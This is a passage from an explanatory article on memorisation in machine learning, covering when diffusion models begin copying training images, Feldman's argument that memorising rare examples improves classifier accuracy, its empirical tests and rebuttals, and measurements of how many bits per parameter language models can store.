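| Training photographs | Good faces from | Copies from about |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 310,000 steps |
| 8,192 | 100,000 steps | 2.5 million steps |
| 32,768 | 100,000 steps | 9.8 million steps |

These figures imply that a network trained on fewer than about 330 photographs starts copying them before it produces good faces. When the network was trained on 32,768 photographs, its error on new ones was still close to its training error after 11 million steps.

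Bonnaire and colleagues found that networks begin copying photographs later when the training set is larger. To check whether this was only because the network sees each photograph less often in a larger set, they used the entire set at every step, so that each photograph appeared equally often whatever the size of the set. The delay remained, and they attribute it to the order in which networks learn. The exact optimum contains a smooth part, which resembles the true distribution of faces, and sharp local detail around each photograph. Networks learn smooth functions first, and the sharp detail takes longer to learn as the number of photographs grows.

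Doubling the width of the network halved both the time it took to produce good faces and the time until the first copies of training images appeared. If the training set is large enough for a given network, the network cannot represent the exact optimum, so it never copies, however long it trains. Other researchers have found that the network's design and a large step size in training also prevent copying.

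Small greyscale faces are much simpler than the images commercial generators produce, but the pattern also appears in other models. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports that the training time before memorisation starts grows in proportion to the size of the training set in every image and language diffusion model tested.

An average over the whole training set can hide copying of unusual images. According to *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), copying depends on how many training examples lie near a given point. Where examples are dense, their bumps merge into a good estimate, but in sparse regions single bumps still dominate. The image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E have reproduced some of their training images.

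### The case for memorising rare examples

Copying is a failure in an image generator, but a classifier may need to memorise. In the paper that defined the counterfactual memorisation score, Feldman argued that on many natural datasets a learner has to memorise some labels to get close to the lowest possible error. The argument has three premises:

1. Each class is a mixture of many types, and a large share of the data comes from rare types. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species from many angles.
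2. A learner often cannot label a type correctly until it has seen an example of it.
3. When a type appears only once in the sample, the learner cannot know whether it is moderately rare or almost unique.

Memorising the label of an almost unique example is useless, since nothing like it will appear again. But if the example belongs to a type that makes up about 1/*n* of the data, where *n* is the sample size, the stored label will help with later examples. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, so the best policy is to memorise both.

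Feldman proved a formula for the cost of not doing so:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of examples of one-off types that the learner gets wrong)

The factor τ is the average frequency of a type, given that it appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type,

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n*−1)]

where E stands for the average over types. Suppose there are 50,000 types, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 50,000 examples. Then τ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. A learner that guesses among ten classes on these types gets 90% of them wrong, so its error is higher by 0.47 × 17% × 90%, or about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error in this example is about 15%.

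The argument also covers wrong labels, as long as the label a learner sees is more likely to be right than any other. In Feldman's setting, a method that does not fit every label does worse, which is a stronger result than those on harmless interpolation, where such a method can do just as well.

A memorised example helps a learner in a similar way to a stored example in a nearest-neighbour method, because the label is useful only if the learner also applies it to similar inputs. Feldman notes that the argument therefore applies to nearest neighbours, and expects it to apply to deep networks too.

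### Testing the argument on images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated memorisation scores from thousands of networks trained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, about 32% of training photographs had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. Most randomly chosen photographs are easy to predict from the others, which probably explains why removing them lowers accuracy less.

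ImageNet had 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training photograph substantially improved accuracy on a test photograph of the same class. These pairs involved 1,462 test photographs (2.9% of the test set), of which 1,298 depended on a single training photograph. The two photographs in a pair usually looked alike.

On CIFAR-100, removing the training photographs in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, reduced accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the test photographs in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. These drops overstate how much the removed photographs would help on new data, because the researchers had chosen them for their effect on the same test set. Some pairs, especially those with the strongest effects, were near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these were similar photographs from different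 series.

Most of the memorisation took place before the last layer. When the researchers kept the features of a fully trained network and retrained only the last layer on subsets, 38 training examples had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. In the fully trained network's features, memorised photographs were already close to others of the same class.

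*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reduced memorisation while training a network on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training photographs. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 photographs. Some larger classes improved and others did not. This fits the argument well, although the method may also have made it harder for the network to learn general features from a few examples.

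Memorising rare features can also help a model make good predictions on combinations of them that never appeared in training, as *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves for a linear model.

### Replies to the argument

The second premise depends on the learner, since a type that a weak network can only memorise may be predictable for a better one. Lukasik and colleagues compared image classifiers of different depths and found that on CIFAR-100 the average memorisation score rose up to a network of 20 layers and then fell slightly. By that depth the networks fitted nearly all the training data, and deeper ones got better at predicting examples they had not seen. Most examples needed less memorisation as networks grew, though the exceptions included many ambiguous and mislabelled photographs. But on ImageNet the average score was still rising at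 the largest size tested, because even that network did not fit all its training data.

Distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one's predictions, reduced memorisation and improved accuracy on new photographs. It mostly affected the examples that larger networks memorise more. Some of the memorisation in ordinary training is therefore unnecessary. But the larger network had been trained on the same rare examples and could pass on what it learned from them, so distillation is not clear evidence of learning without memorisation.

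An older reply came from a 2017 study by Devansh Arpit and colleagues, which used several techniques to make networks worse at fitting random labels without much loss of accuracy on real ones. Feldman answers that nearly all these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly. With the two techniques where they did not, accuracy on new data fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

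Privacy research also provides some evidence that memorisation helps accuracy. Differentially private training limits the influence of any single example, which prevents the network from memorising that example's label. In one comparison that Feldman cites, it reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a dataset of house numbers. Private training also adds noise to learning, so the loss of memorisation may not explain all of the drop.

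How much memorisation is useful depends on the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, observes that it helps when few labels are wrong and may hurt when many are. On MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has thousands of examples, Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs in which memorising a training example substantially improved accuracy on a test example.

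### How much a language model can store

The amount of text a language model can memorise depends on how much information its weights can hold. Morris and colleagues measured this by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. A random string takes a known number of bits to transmit. If a trained model can predict the string well enough to encode it in fewer bits, the model must have stored the difference. As the training set grew, total storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised this only from 3.51 to 3.83.

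Other measurements gave lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models on invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust an already trained language model.

| Measurement | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
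| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5–3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts, each seen 100 times | 1 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences, in an adapter | at least 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels, in very small Transformers | 0.8 |

The differences come partly from the length of training, as the two results on invented facts show, and partly from the type of model.

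At 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which could therefore store about one bit for every 520 tokens. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, but even ten times that capacity would be too little to store the whole training text as a lookup table. The model could still store many individual passages word for word.

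When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text instead of random strings, models with small datasets memorised individual texts. Once the data exceeded what a model could store, the model retained less about particular texts and more about patterns that many texts share.
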